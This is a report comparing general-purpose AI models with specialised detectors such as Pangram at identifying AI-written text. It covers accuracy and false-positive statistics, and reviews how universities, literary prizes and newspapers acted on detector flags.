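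A student and the teacher checking the essay might use the same chatbot, which could make detection easier or harder. Vals AI separately tested whether frontier models could identify passages they had rewritten. Desai and colleagues found little sign that using the same model affected detection of newly generated stories. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave higher AI scores to Sol's stories than to Opus 5.5's, so Opus 5.5 was not especially likely to flag its own writing.

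### One prompt on 36,427 documents

The comparison that Desai and colleagues published in December 2026 is far larger. They collected 37,575 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and academic papers. Several of these datasets come from earlier detector tests, such as the one by Jabarian and Imas and the ARB benchmark of rewritten text. The researchers dropped 694 documents with unclear labels and 454 that at least one model had failed to answer, which left 36,427:

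- 11,689 fully human texts
- 16,149 fully AI texts
- 8,539 texts with human ideas in AI prose
- 50 stories with AI ideas in human prose

The study tested 72 general-purpose models from 13 developers, released between July 2024 and November 2026, and gave every model the same prompt. Running every model on the full corpus would have been expensive, so only ten judged it, while all 72 judged a sample of 860 documents. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model overall, judged only the sample.

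The table shows how often each system correctly identified who wrote the prose in the sample. The last column gives each system's average accuracy at identifying who came up with the ideas.

| System | Fully human (229) | AI ideas, human prose (50) | Fully AI (287) | Human ideas, AI prose (294) | Accuracy on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% | 96.6% |
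| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 98% | 98.3% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 96% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6% | 100% | 96.9% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 98.7% | 76% | 95.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 99.1% | 84% | 92.7% | 52.7% | 76.2% |
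| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 99.6% | 70% | 89.5% | 51.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 85.6% | 56% | 89.5% | 53.4% | 72.9% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96% | 96.5% | not scored | – |
| ProseLens | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% | – |
| IdeaLens | – | – | – | – | 86.3% |

Fable 5.2 and Pangram 4.1 each missed ten of the 287 fully AI texts and flagged none of the fully human texts as AI. GPT-6.1 Sol missed four AI texts but flagged one human text.

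The averages in the paper make the general models look slightly better than this. Across the three categories in which the researchers scored Pangram, it averages 97.5% and Fable 5.2 averages 98.8%. The whole difference comes from Pangram calling two of the 50 human-written stories AI, because the average gives those 50 stories as much weight as the 287 fully AI texts.

Most of the spread in the last column comes from the same 50 stories. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 49 of them and Gemini 4 Argon in only 15, while the frontier models scored within a few points of each other on the other three categories. Each story moves a model's average by half a percentage point, so the ranking on ideas is much less certain than the ranking on prose.

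### The category without a Pangram score

Frontier models correctly identified the prose as AI-written in 77% to 81% of texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose. The researchers count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, but Pangram ignores the lightest edits, so they did not score it on these texts.

Most of the frontier models' remaining mistakes are in this category, including 57 of GPT-6 Astra's 64 errors on prose in the sample. Many of these texts may be too lightly edited for anyone to recognise. The results on private writing support this explanation. When Vals AI required rewrites to change more than half of the wording, Opus 5.5 must have caught at least 96.8% of them.

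It was fair to leave Pangram out of the category of human drafts improved by a model, but the largest comparison therefore can't show how Pangram compares with the general models on these texts. ProseLens caught only 48.2% of them, about 30 percentage points less than the frontier models, but it was trained on Pangram's labels and so probably shares Pangram's tolerance for light edits. A fairer test would sort the texts by how much of each one the model had changed and compare the systems at each level.

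### False accusations in English and other languages

The full corpus gives much better estimates of false positives than the sample. These estimates use 9,687 human texts in English. They exclude the other 2,002 human texts, which were either in other languages, where the researchers suspected machine translation, or web pages with problems such as AI-written summaries.

The number of excluded texts that each system flagged can be estimated by subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly classified 99.0% of all 11,689 human texts, so it made about 117 errors. Only ten of those were in the English set, which leaves about 107 among the 2,002 excluded texts. The third column of the table gives the same estimate for each system. These figures are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded.

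| System | English human texts flagged (of 9,687) | Excluded human texts flagged (of 2,002) | Fully AI texts caught (of 16,149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0 | about 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | about 1.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | about 3.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | about 5.3% | 98.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram performed equally well on English text, as far as this test can measure. Each caught about 97% of the AI texts. One wrongly flagged a single human text and the other flagged none, which is too small a difference to rank them.

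The case that general models match specialised detectors is weaker for Opus 5.5 and Sol. If they were as reliable as Pangram on human text, a split of ten errors to none would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests. Both catch more AI text, so they are not worse detectors overall, but at their default thresholds they are more likely to flag human writing as AI-generated. Among 9,000 human essays, a false positive rate of 0.10% would wrongly flag about nine, and Carbon's rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about one.

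Fable 5.2's false positive rate is much less certain because the researchers ran it only on the sample. It flagged none of 229 human texts, which is compatible with any rate up to about 1.3%, so this result doesn't show that its rate is as low as Pangram's or Carbon's.

The English set contains some evidence on second-language writers, because the corpus includes 657 essays by English learners. If all of them were in the English set, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Carbon flagged at most one. The upper bound on Pangram's false-positive rate for these essays would then be about 0.5%, far below the 61% rate for older detectors on such essays in 2023.

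The excluded texts are harder to interpret because some contain AI writing or machine translation, so some of the flags may be correct. Sol flagged roughly nine times as many of these texts as Pangram, and it may have detected AI involvement that Pangram missed. But if most of their authors wrote them unaided, Sol would be a poor choice for judging writing in other languages. Only tests on human texts of known origin in those languages could show which explanation is right. Until then, the claim that general models match Pangram on false accusations applies only to English. The detection rates in the table do not have this limit, since they cover AI texts in every language in the corpus.

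### Two years of improvement

The 860-document sample also shows that prompting improved quickly. The last column gives the share of texts on which a model was right about both the prose and the ideas, averaged over the four categories.

| Model | Released | Prose | Ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
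| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

The studies that dismissed prompting as a way to detect AI text were therefore right about the models they tested. GPT-4o was barely better than chance on prose, and even GPT-5.2 misclassified one text in four.

General models' progress in detecting AI-written prose has slowed since the middle of 2026. Across the whole sample, Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.9% right in November 2025, Opus 5 got 90.1% in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 got 90.9% in September. OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than the ones they replaced. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 91.0%, but the difference is 14 texts and could be chance. If most of the remaining errors are on texts that a model barely changed, accuracy may not be able to rise much further.

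The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still well behind Pangram and the closed models that match it. The gap is small on the easy cases. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught 95.1% of the fully AI texts and wrongly flagged three of 229 human ones. It did much worse when the prose and ideas came from different authors, correctly identifying 61.9% of the texts with AI prose and human ideas and 76% of those with human prose and AI ideas. The ideas seem to influence its verdict on the prose. The gap matters to institutions that want to keep private writing on their own computers, because they cannot run the closed models there.

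### Why prompting began to work

Newer models may detect AI text better because they were trained on much more of it. GPT-4's training data came mostly from a time when the web contained little AI writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text on better-quality web pages from August 2026 is AI-generated, and they suggest that exposure to such text has probably improved detection.

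n8programs tested the idea by putting labelled examples in the prompt. With four human and four AI passages to learn from, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. A model that lacked the ability to tell the two apart could not have gained so much from eight passages, so n8programs concludes that GPT-4 simply did not know what AI writing looked like.

For a second, harder experiment, n8programs selected 763 human and 763 AI passages that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misjudged twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 86.8% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released two months earlier, got 72.9%. With eight labelled examples each of human and AI text, the scores rose to 96.2% and 93.8%, closing most of the gap between the two models.

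The examples may have helped for other reasons too. Seeing both answers would correct a model's bias towards one of them. The examples also came from the same dataset as the test passages, so the models could have learned that dataset's peculiarities. But examples lowered GPT-4o-mini's score when Baidya and colleagues tried them. For their larger models, they picked examples that resembled the text being classified, while n8programs picked examples at random. A human example on the same topic as an AI text might mislead a model that relies too much on content.

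The other explanation is that newer models are more capable in general. Across 61 models, accuracy in the tests by Desai and colleagues correlated at 0.94 with a standard index of general capability. This correlation fits both explanations, because the most capable models are also mostly the newest and were trained on the most AI text.

In two pairs of models of similar age, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 about two weeks apart, and their training data probably contained similar amounts of AI writing. Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly in 90.9% of the sample and Haiku 5.5 in 76.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, released less than three weeks apart, scored 92.6% and 79.8%. Exposure to AI writing is therefore not enough on its own to make a model a good detector, and a company's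 cheaper model is not a safe substitute for its more expensive one.

Better prompts explain little of the improvement on prose. Desai and colleagues tested four versions of their prompt with GPT-6.1 Sol on about 5,500 documents, and the model's accuracy on prose was 88.3% with a bare question and 89.8% with the final version. The prompt mattered much more when the model judged whether the ideas came from AI. Accuracy on ideas rose from 85.0% to 97.0%, and the FPR fell from 22.9% to 2.2%. A teacher who casually asks a chatbot whether a student's ideas came from AI could therefore get far more false positives than the published results suggest.

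Reasoning before answering improved GPT-5.5's results on the hard passages by a few percentage points, but gave Sonnet 4.6 a significant gain only when the prompt had no examples. Even at its best, GPT-5.5 with reasoning wrongly flagged 35 of the 763 human passages (4.59%). n8programs considers this rate too high even for casual use and recommends Pangram instead. The rate overstates the risk on ordinary writing, because the human passages in the test were all ones that another model had already wrongly flagged.

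### Texts published after the models' release

Most of the 24 datasets are public, so the general models and Pangram may have trained on the test texts. Desai and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways. Their test with changed dates showed that the strongest models did not rely on dates, but only tests on new texts can rule out memorisation.

The researchers therefore tested 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main corpus, so memorisation can't explain most of the performance. A drop of that size would still matter in practice, because a detector whose accuracy fell from 98% to 94.6% would make nearly three times as many mistakes. But in a sample of 200 stories it amounts to only about seven texts, so some of the difference may be chance.

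The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models had been released. Nobody knew for certain whether a person or AI had written each article, so the researchers treated Pangram 4.1's labels as correct. The frontier models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. Among the articles that Pangram labelled human-written, the frontier models labelled between 0.5% and 5% as AI-written.

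This test measures agreement with Pangram, not accuracy, so no model can score better than Pangram. If a model correctly identifies an AI article that Pangram missed, the test counts that as a false positive. If both miss the article, the test counts both as right.

Pangram labelled 812 of the articles human, and Carbon flagged about four of them. Pangram missed 3.3% of fully AI texts in the main corpus. If it missed the same share of AI articles here, about six of the 812 would be AI-written. Carbon's four flags could all be among those six, or they could all be wrong. At the upper end of the range, a model that flagged 5% of the articles would have flagged about 41, far more than the six expected misses. More of these flags could be correct if the newest chatbots get past Pangram more often, and Nakajima and Mizuno found that an earlier version of Pangram missed most of one new model's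 rewrites.

The private writing Vals AI used is better evidence against contamination, because its labels did not come from a detector. Together, the two studies make it very unlikely that the general models are just recalling the test texts. Neither study has enough new writing known to be human to check an FPR as low as 0.01%.

### How independent the comparison is

Pangram is the only commercial detector in the comparison by Desai and colleagues. The other two specialised systems, the research models from *IdeaLens*, were trained on Pangram's labels, so they could repeat any mistakes in those labels.

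Pangram made fewer errors than GPTZero and Originality.ai in most of the tests that included all three. A model that matches Pangram would probably also beat the other two, but the study did not test this.

Two of the paper's co-authors work for companies with a stake in the results: Bradley Emi at Pangram Labs and John Wieting at Google DeepMind. Pangram Labs also gave the project credits for using its detector, and a Google programme gave one of the researchers an award. Pangram Labs has little to gain from a paper that finds a much cheaper alternative to its product, while Google benefits from the strong result for Gemini 4 Carbon. Pangram also supplied the credits for the earlier experiments by n8programs, and its chief executive suggested the idea. Neither study looks like advertising for Pangram, but people with no connection to any of the companies should check the decisions that most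 affected Pangram's score, such as leaving it out of one category and counting AI-assisted text as half AI. Many of the datasets are public, so other researchers could do this.

### Imitations of human authors

The comparisons provide the least evidence about text that imitates a particular author, where specialised detectors are weakest. Pangram 3.3.2 missed a quarter of the scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test, which included no general-purpose models as detectors.

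Desai and colleagues' corpus includes 297 AI texts from Epoch AI's study, but they make up less than 2% of its fully AI texts. A system could miss all of them and still catch 97% of the rest of the corpus, so the overall detection rate is almost no guide to how well a system detects imitations. Comparing the general models with the current version of Pangram on imitations would require a separate score for these texts.

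General models could plausibly do better than specialised detectors at identifying imitations of a particular author, because they can consider content as well as style, and an imitation may invent a study or attribute an unlikely opinion to the author. They could also do worse, because a convincing imitation may lead a model to identify the text as the author's own. The Vals AI test is the closest available evidence, since it used models instructed to keep the writer's voice, and Opus 5.5 still made only eight errors. But those models rewrote a real document by the author, whereas an imitation on a new subject contains only what the model has invented, which gives a detector different clues.

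### What a specialised detector still offers

If a general model is as accurate as Pangram on ordinary English text, the choice between them depends mostly on practical concerns. Anyone who relies on a published error rate needs the system to stay the same. Developers often update general-purpose models for reasons unrelated to detection, and a new version may classify text differently.

Desai and colleagues tested two builds of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the sample, and accuracy on prose fell from 80.7% for the September build to 74.2% for the October one. The October build wrongly flagged 33 of the 229 human texts (14.4%), while a model listed under the same name flagged only 2.15% of the English human texts in the full corpus. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and the most likely reason is that the full run used the September build. A school that checked the model in September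 could have been using a much less reliable build under the same name a month later.

Specialised detectors change too; Pangram Labs withdrew version 3.3.2 a few months after releasing it. A company that sells detection has a reason, though, to test each version on human writing before release and to report the results. An institution can be certain that a model will stay the same only if it downloads and runs the model itself, but the open models that allow this are the least accurate.

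Another advantage of specialised detectors is repeatability. A prompted model can give different answers to the same question, and a few of the frontier models' verdicts on 190 dated documents changed when the researchers reran the prompt. Such changes have little effect on an average over thousands of texts, but they matter a great deal to a student whose essay is judged AI-written on one run and human-written on the next. An institution that uses a general model could run the prompt several times and act only if the verdicts agree, but that multiplies the cost.

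A specialised detector may also allow a finer choice of threshold. General models can meet a loose limit on false positives. With its threshold set to allow an FPR of up to 1%, Opus 5.5's detection rate on all AI prose rose from 93.0% to 96.1%. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.01% is harder because the scores must separate one human text in 10,000 from the others. A share that a model writes in its answer may be too coarse for that. Baidya and colleagues got finer scores by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, but companies do not always reveal these probabilities for closed models. Some specialised detectors also give coarse scores. Nearly all of GPTZero's, for example, were close to 0 or 1.

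General models are better at giving explanations and judging ideas, and they are usually cheaper. The table shows the cost of checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words.

| System | Cost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $55 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $195 |
| Pangram 4.1 | $376 |

The price comparison is approximate because the prices for Sol and Pangram are standard list prices, while the others are what Desai and colleagues recorded in their own runs. Sol costs about one fourteenth as much as Pangram, but it wrongly flagged ten human-written texts as AI-generated, while Pangram flagged none. Carbon, the general model closest to Pangram on false positives, costs about a quarter as much as Pangram.

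An institution could also use both kinds of system, running Sol on every text and Pangram only on those that Sol flags. If Sol flagged a tenth of the texts, this would cost about $65 per 1,000 texts. On the English human texts in the corpus, Pangram would have cleared all ten writers that Sol wrongly flagged. Sol caught 98.9% of the fully AI-generated texts and Pangram 96.7%, so the two-step check would have caught between 95.6% and 96.7%.

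## What happens when detectors are used on real writing

Real cases are a poor guide to a detector's accuracy. Testers can count its mistakes because they know who wrote each text, but a teacher or a prize jury usually doesn't know and may never find out. When a detector flags a text, the writer may admit to using AI, produce dated drafts, or deny it without having any evidence. Real cases are still useful for learning which errors cause trouble and what people need besides a score.

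### Universities that stopped using detectors

Washington State University cancelled its AI detection contract in February 2026. The supplier was Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism checker, which the university kept. The vice provost, Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, gave instructors three reasons:

- In autumn 2024, Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments at the university. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them.
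- Students were angry and distressed about false accusations. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases that reached a hearing board ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the instructor had submitted a detector's result and no other evidence.
- Only instructors could see the detector's report, so students could not raise a problem before the instructor did.

The estimate of 1,485 depends on the assumed FPR of 1%. Davis took that rate from the low end of the 1–2% that he attributes to Turnitin, and noted that it is disputed. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Turnitin's own 2023 figure was less than 1% for whole documents and about 4% for single sentences. The calculation also treats every assessment as human-written. If a fifth were AI-written, the same rate would give about 1,190 false flags. At an FPR of 0.01%, there would be at most 15.

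The 33% figure shows that many instructors ignored or didn't know about the university's existing rule against using a detector as the only evidence. It doesn't measure the detector's accuracy, because under that rule these cases would have failed even if every flag had been correct.

Some faculty members objected to the decision. A post on the WSU Faculty Senate's forum, *Re: Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation*, complained that the change came mid-semester without warning and that the memo blamed the software for uses the university had already banned. Some instructors had treated a flag as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The post also asked how the university had measured the students' distress. The Senate replied that the contract's renewal date had determined the timing and agreed that faculty should have had more notice.

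Other universities made the same choice much earlier. GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools* dates the decision to April 2023 at the University of Michigan-Dearborn and September 2024 at Oregon State. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after estimating that it could have mislabelled about 750, or 1%, of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. Yale lists the feature as "currently disabled", and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to buy a detector for the whole campus. Davis lists six American universities that have banned Turnitin's detector from misconduct cases, including Oregon State, Berkeley and Michigan State.

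*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 policy documents on generative AI. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 avoided or banned them, five allowed a result only as an indicator, and one relied on supervised or locked-down exams instead. Only one, from United Arab Emirates University, required detectors. The University of the Witwatersrand, in South Africa, turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023. The other 32 documents did not mention detectors, yet the study describes its findings as a near-consensus against detection.

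Many of these decisions predate the detectors that did best in recent tests, and the best-documented ones concern only Turnitin, so they are weak evidence about Pangram or a frontier model. A more accurate detector would resolve Davis's first objection, but a student would still face a score with no supporting evidence.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation's annual short story prize drew 7,806 entries in 2026. In May the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Readers soon accused Nazir of using AI.

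*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), said the magazine had asked Claude whether the story was AI-generated. Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few passages did not fit the pattern. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes Rausing as saying of the suspected AI use that "perhaps we never will know".

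*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without the writers' permission. The detector flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in those of two other writers.

Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. The Foundation had not used detectors before choosing the winners, and said that without a reliable tool, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" (ThePrint, *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?*, 2026). It then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. It talked at length with the writers about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents (Brittle Paper, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use*, 2026). The Foundation cleared all five regional winners and named Nazir the overall winner on July 1 (Tashfia, *Jamir Nazir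 wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* stopped publishing the prize's winners.

Desai and colleagues write that *Granta* was not naive to ask Claude, "but just a few months early". In their tests, Anthropic's Opus models identified who wrote the prose in 75% of the sample in November 2025 and 90% in July 2026. Accuracy between those figures doesn't justify the words "almost certainly", and later models' success doesn't make an answer from May correct. The Foundation's review is better evidence about this story because it looked at how the writers produced their work.

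### The Caine Prize

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own and drew on his family's life, according to *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). He also rejected the suggestion that a change from his earlier style was suspicious, saying that writers can improve a great deal in five years.

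The prize's trustees opened a review on October 11 and closed it a month later. The Caine Prize's *Press* page gives the main findings. Reviewers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. Kundizeza had worked on the story from April to June 2025 in four Word documents, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the award stood. From 2027 the prize will require a declaration about AI use for every submission and publish its process for handling complaints.

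*The Atlantic* defended its article, telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners 100% human (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). This is useful evidence that Pangram doesn't generally mistake prize-winning African fiction for AI. But by the 3/n rule, it is compatible with an FPR of up to 12% on such stories, and most of the earlier winning stories are old enough that Pangram Labs could have trained on them.

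The review's evidence is also limited. File metadata can show when a document existed and how long someone had it open, but retyping a chatbot's text leaves a similar record. An outsider checking the finding would want to see how the sentences changed between the four drafts. Neither the flag nor the review proves who wrote the story, so a tester could not count the case as a false positive or a correct detection.

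Assuming the Commonwealth Prize had five regional winners every year, Pangram has now checked about 100 winning stories across the two prizes and flagged four. With an FPR of 1%, four or more false flags would occur only about 2% of the time, and with an FPR of 0.1%, about four times in a million. Either Pangram's FPR is far higher on contemporary prize fiction than tests on other writing suggest, or at least one of the flagged writers used AI. These figures don't establish which explanation is right or whether any particular writer used AI. Testing Pangram on recent stories written under supervision by comparable authors would directly measure its FPR on this kind of fiction.

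By contrast, NPR reports that a third prize, the Prix Goncourt (France's leading literary award), investigated the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien in September and dropped his novel from its longlist, although he denied using AI.

### Druckenmiller and two other opinion pieces

Pangram classified Stanley Druckenmiller's *Wall Street Journal* piece as 100% AI-generated. Of the three main publishing cases, this is the only one in which the author confirmed using AI. However, he told NOTUS that AI had not written "the whole thing" and that he had rejected many of its suggestions (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). His admission confirms that he used AI, as Pangram's flag indicated, but it doesn't confirm the 100% score.

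Cases like this one can't be used to estimate how often Pangram is right. Mistaken flags are rarely confirmed, because a writer's denial usually doesn't settle the case the way an admission does. A list of settled cases would therefore make any detector look more accurate than it is.

The newspaper said that Druckenmiller had broken no rule, and it added no disclosure to the article, according to Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Two other professors' articles from the same month had different outcomes, which Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, compares:

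| Writer | Pangram score | What the writer used AI for | Did it break the outlet's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckenmiller, *Wall Street Journal* | 100% | Helping to write the piece | No |
| Ricardo Hausmann, *Financial Times* | Over 70% | Shortening a longer draft | Yes |
| Zvezdelina Stankova, *San Francisco Standard* | 33% | Editing | No |

Hausmann, whose text had the middle score, was the only one of the three writers who broke a rule. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* prohibits AI in the writing process and added a note to his column. Pangram was right that a model had worked on all three texts, but an editor still had to read the outlet's policy to know whether that was allowed.

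### The dispute over acting on a score

The linguist Emily M. Bender, writing about the Caine Prize case, points out that a detector's high accuracy can't settle whether one particular text is AI-written, because accuracy is an average over a test set. She also objects to a Pangram Labs case study headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", because the only support for that claim is Pangram's scores for the stories.

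*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a proposal for academic publishing, argues that a score of 0.87 makes no specific claim that an author could rebut or an editor could explain. A better detector would have the same problem if it still returned only a score. Under the proposal, each journal or conference would state, before seeing any cases, how many false accusations it will tolerate, because it can't choose that number honestly afterward.

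Defenders of detection reply that the technology works. Owen (2026), in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, quotes the critic Brunella Tipismana Urbano, who compares denying that detectors can find most AI text to denying that airplanes or vaccines exist. The comparison is reasonable for the default prose of current chatbots, but it concerns the detection rate, and a fair accusation also requires a low FPR. The stronger argument is that the best detectors have an FPR so low that a flag is strong evidence even against one person. *The Atlantic* argued more cautiously that a flag from one of the most accurate tools justified publicly raising the possibility of AI use.

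Whether a flag is strong enough to act on depends on the stakes as well as the base rate. Suppose that wrongly acting against a human writer does k times as much harm as letting one AI text through. Acting on a flag alone then does less harm than ignoring it only if the odds that the flag is correct are greater than k:

π/(1 − π) × D/F > k

Here π is the share of texts that are AI-generated, D is the detection rate and F is the FPR. The table gives the smallest π that meets this condition for a detector that catches 97% of AI text.

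| One false accusation is as bad as | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed AI text | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 missed AI texts | 51% | 1% |
| 1,000 missed AI texts | 91% | 9% |

The first row might apply to a website that removes spam, and the last row to a university that expels students. With an FPR of 1%, Bender's side is clearly right about expulsion, because a flag would be enough to justify expelling a student only if more than nine in ten essays were AI-written. With an FPR of 0.01%, the defenders have a good case in any course where AI writing is common. Their case is weaker for a prize where perhaps one story in a hundred is AI-written, although a flag there would still be a good reason to ask questions.

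People often ignore the base rate. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint describes screening books for an online romance community and takes an FPR of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. That is about right if half the books are AI-written, but if only 1% are, about 1 in 100 flagged books is human-written.

The defenders' case is weakest in its value for F. F should be the FPR for the kind of text and writer being checked, which may be far from a published average. Pangram Labs measured an FPR of 0.49% on poetry with version 3.3. At that rate, and with the stakes in the last row, about 83% of the poems would have to be AI-written for a flag to be enough. Errors can also cluster on a single author, and scanning that author's text again would repeat the mistake.

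The result can also depend on what the accuser submits. deBoer reports getting Pangram to score AI passages as 100% human by placing them inside human writing, and human passages as 100% AI by placing them inside AI writing. These were informal trials, but anyone who relies on a score for an extract should also give the score for the whole document.

Publishing a detector's flag against a named writer does much of the harm of a guilty verdict before anyone has looked at the writer's drafts. A newspaper therefore needs nearly as much evidence as a disciplinary panel before it prints one. *The Atlantic* only raised a possibility, but Kundizeza told NPR that for some people a shadow would always remain over his work.

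### Screening many texts

The FPR matters more when an organisation screens many texts. If nearly all of the Commonwealth Prize's 7,806 entries were human-written, a detector with an FPR of 1% would wrongly flag about 78, and one with an FPR of 0.01% would probably flag none or one. If the organisers rejected flagged entries automatically, they would never learn which flags were mistakes, because the writers would have no chance to object. At either rate, there would be few enough flags for a person to read each flagged entry and ask its author for drafts if doubts remained.

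Missed AI text also matters if the organisers present the remaining entries as human-written. Screening mostly catches people who didn't try to hide their AI use, since imitation and humanizers lower detection rates. A detector that hasn't been updated for a new chatbot may also miss most of that chatbot's rewrites. The organisers could check for this by generating some entries with current models and screening them the same way.

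Screening sends unpublished work to a company, which the writer may not have agreed to. Davis warned instructors that uploading student writing to an outside detector could violate the students' intellectual property rights and FERPA, the US law that protects education records.

### Prompting an inquiry

A detector seems best used the way some Washington State instructors described, as a reason to look more closely. An innocent student who is flagged then faces an awkward conversation instead of a lost grade. If the false positive rate is 1% and only 1% of essays are AI-written, about half of the flags are wrong. But suppose the instructor asks a flagged student to explain the essay's argument, and students who used AI are ten times as likely to fail at this as those who didn't. If the student fails, the chance that the flag was correct rises from about 50% to about 91%. The factor of ten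 is invented, and the calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the interview's, which may not be true because a nervous student writing in a second language could be wrongly flagged and also struggle to explain the essay.

An instructor's own suspicion cannot replace this second step, because even people with long experience of AI writing wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts in research Davis cites. A detector's "human" verdict also should not end an inquiry that began for other reasons, since detectors miss some AI text.

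The choice of which texts to check can be unfair even if the detector is not. NPR reports that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the accusations racist. If a magazine scanned only African prize winners, every writer wrongly flagged would be African, even if the detector were equally accurate on everyone's work. Checking every shortlisted entry, or a random sample, avoids this.

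### Proving misconduct

The case against relying on a detector alone is strongest when a flag can lead to punishment. Turnitin's guide warns against using its AI detection as the only basis for action against a student, and the Authors Guild gives similar advice about writers. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a study that tested four detectors on 160 documents and also advised against using a flag as the sole evidence in high-stakes decisions. Only 40 of those documents were fully human-written, so even if a detector had flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still have been about 7.5%. The test was therefore too small to justify relying on a flag alone.

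A disciplinary panel has to establish that a model produced the text, that the student used it, and that the rules forbade it. A detector's score is evidence only for the first. If the course allows AI proofreading, a detector may correctly flag permitted work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that a model had refined, but fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that were then put through a humanizer. A panel that relied on scores would therefore punish people who openly used a chatbot to polish their prose far more often than people who tried to hide their use of AI.

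Better evidence comes from the writing process. A version history can show whether an essay was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once, and chat logs can show whether the student or the chatbot supplied the argument. Neither is conclusive, because a chatbot can produce convincing rough drafts, and an honest student may have written the essay in one sitting and saved over the file. A school that wants to use drafts as evidence should ask students to keep them from the start of the course, so that no one has to prove their innocence with drafts they had no reason to save.

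### Measuring trends

Detector errors that would be unacceptable in a misconduct case do less harm when nobody is accused. *Organization Science*, a management journal, used Pangram to score the abstracts of about 7,000 submissions. Saunders reports that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release and that manuscripts with detectable AI text accounted for almost all of the increase. Random errors would have little effect on this pattern.

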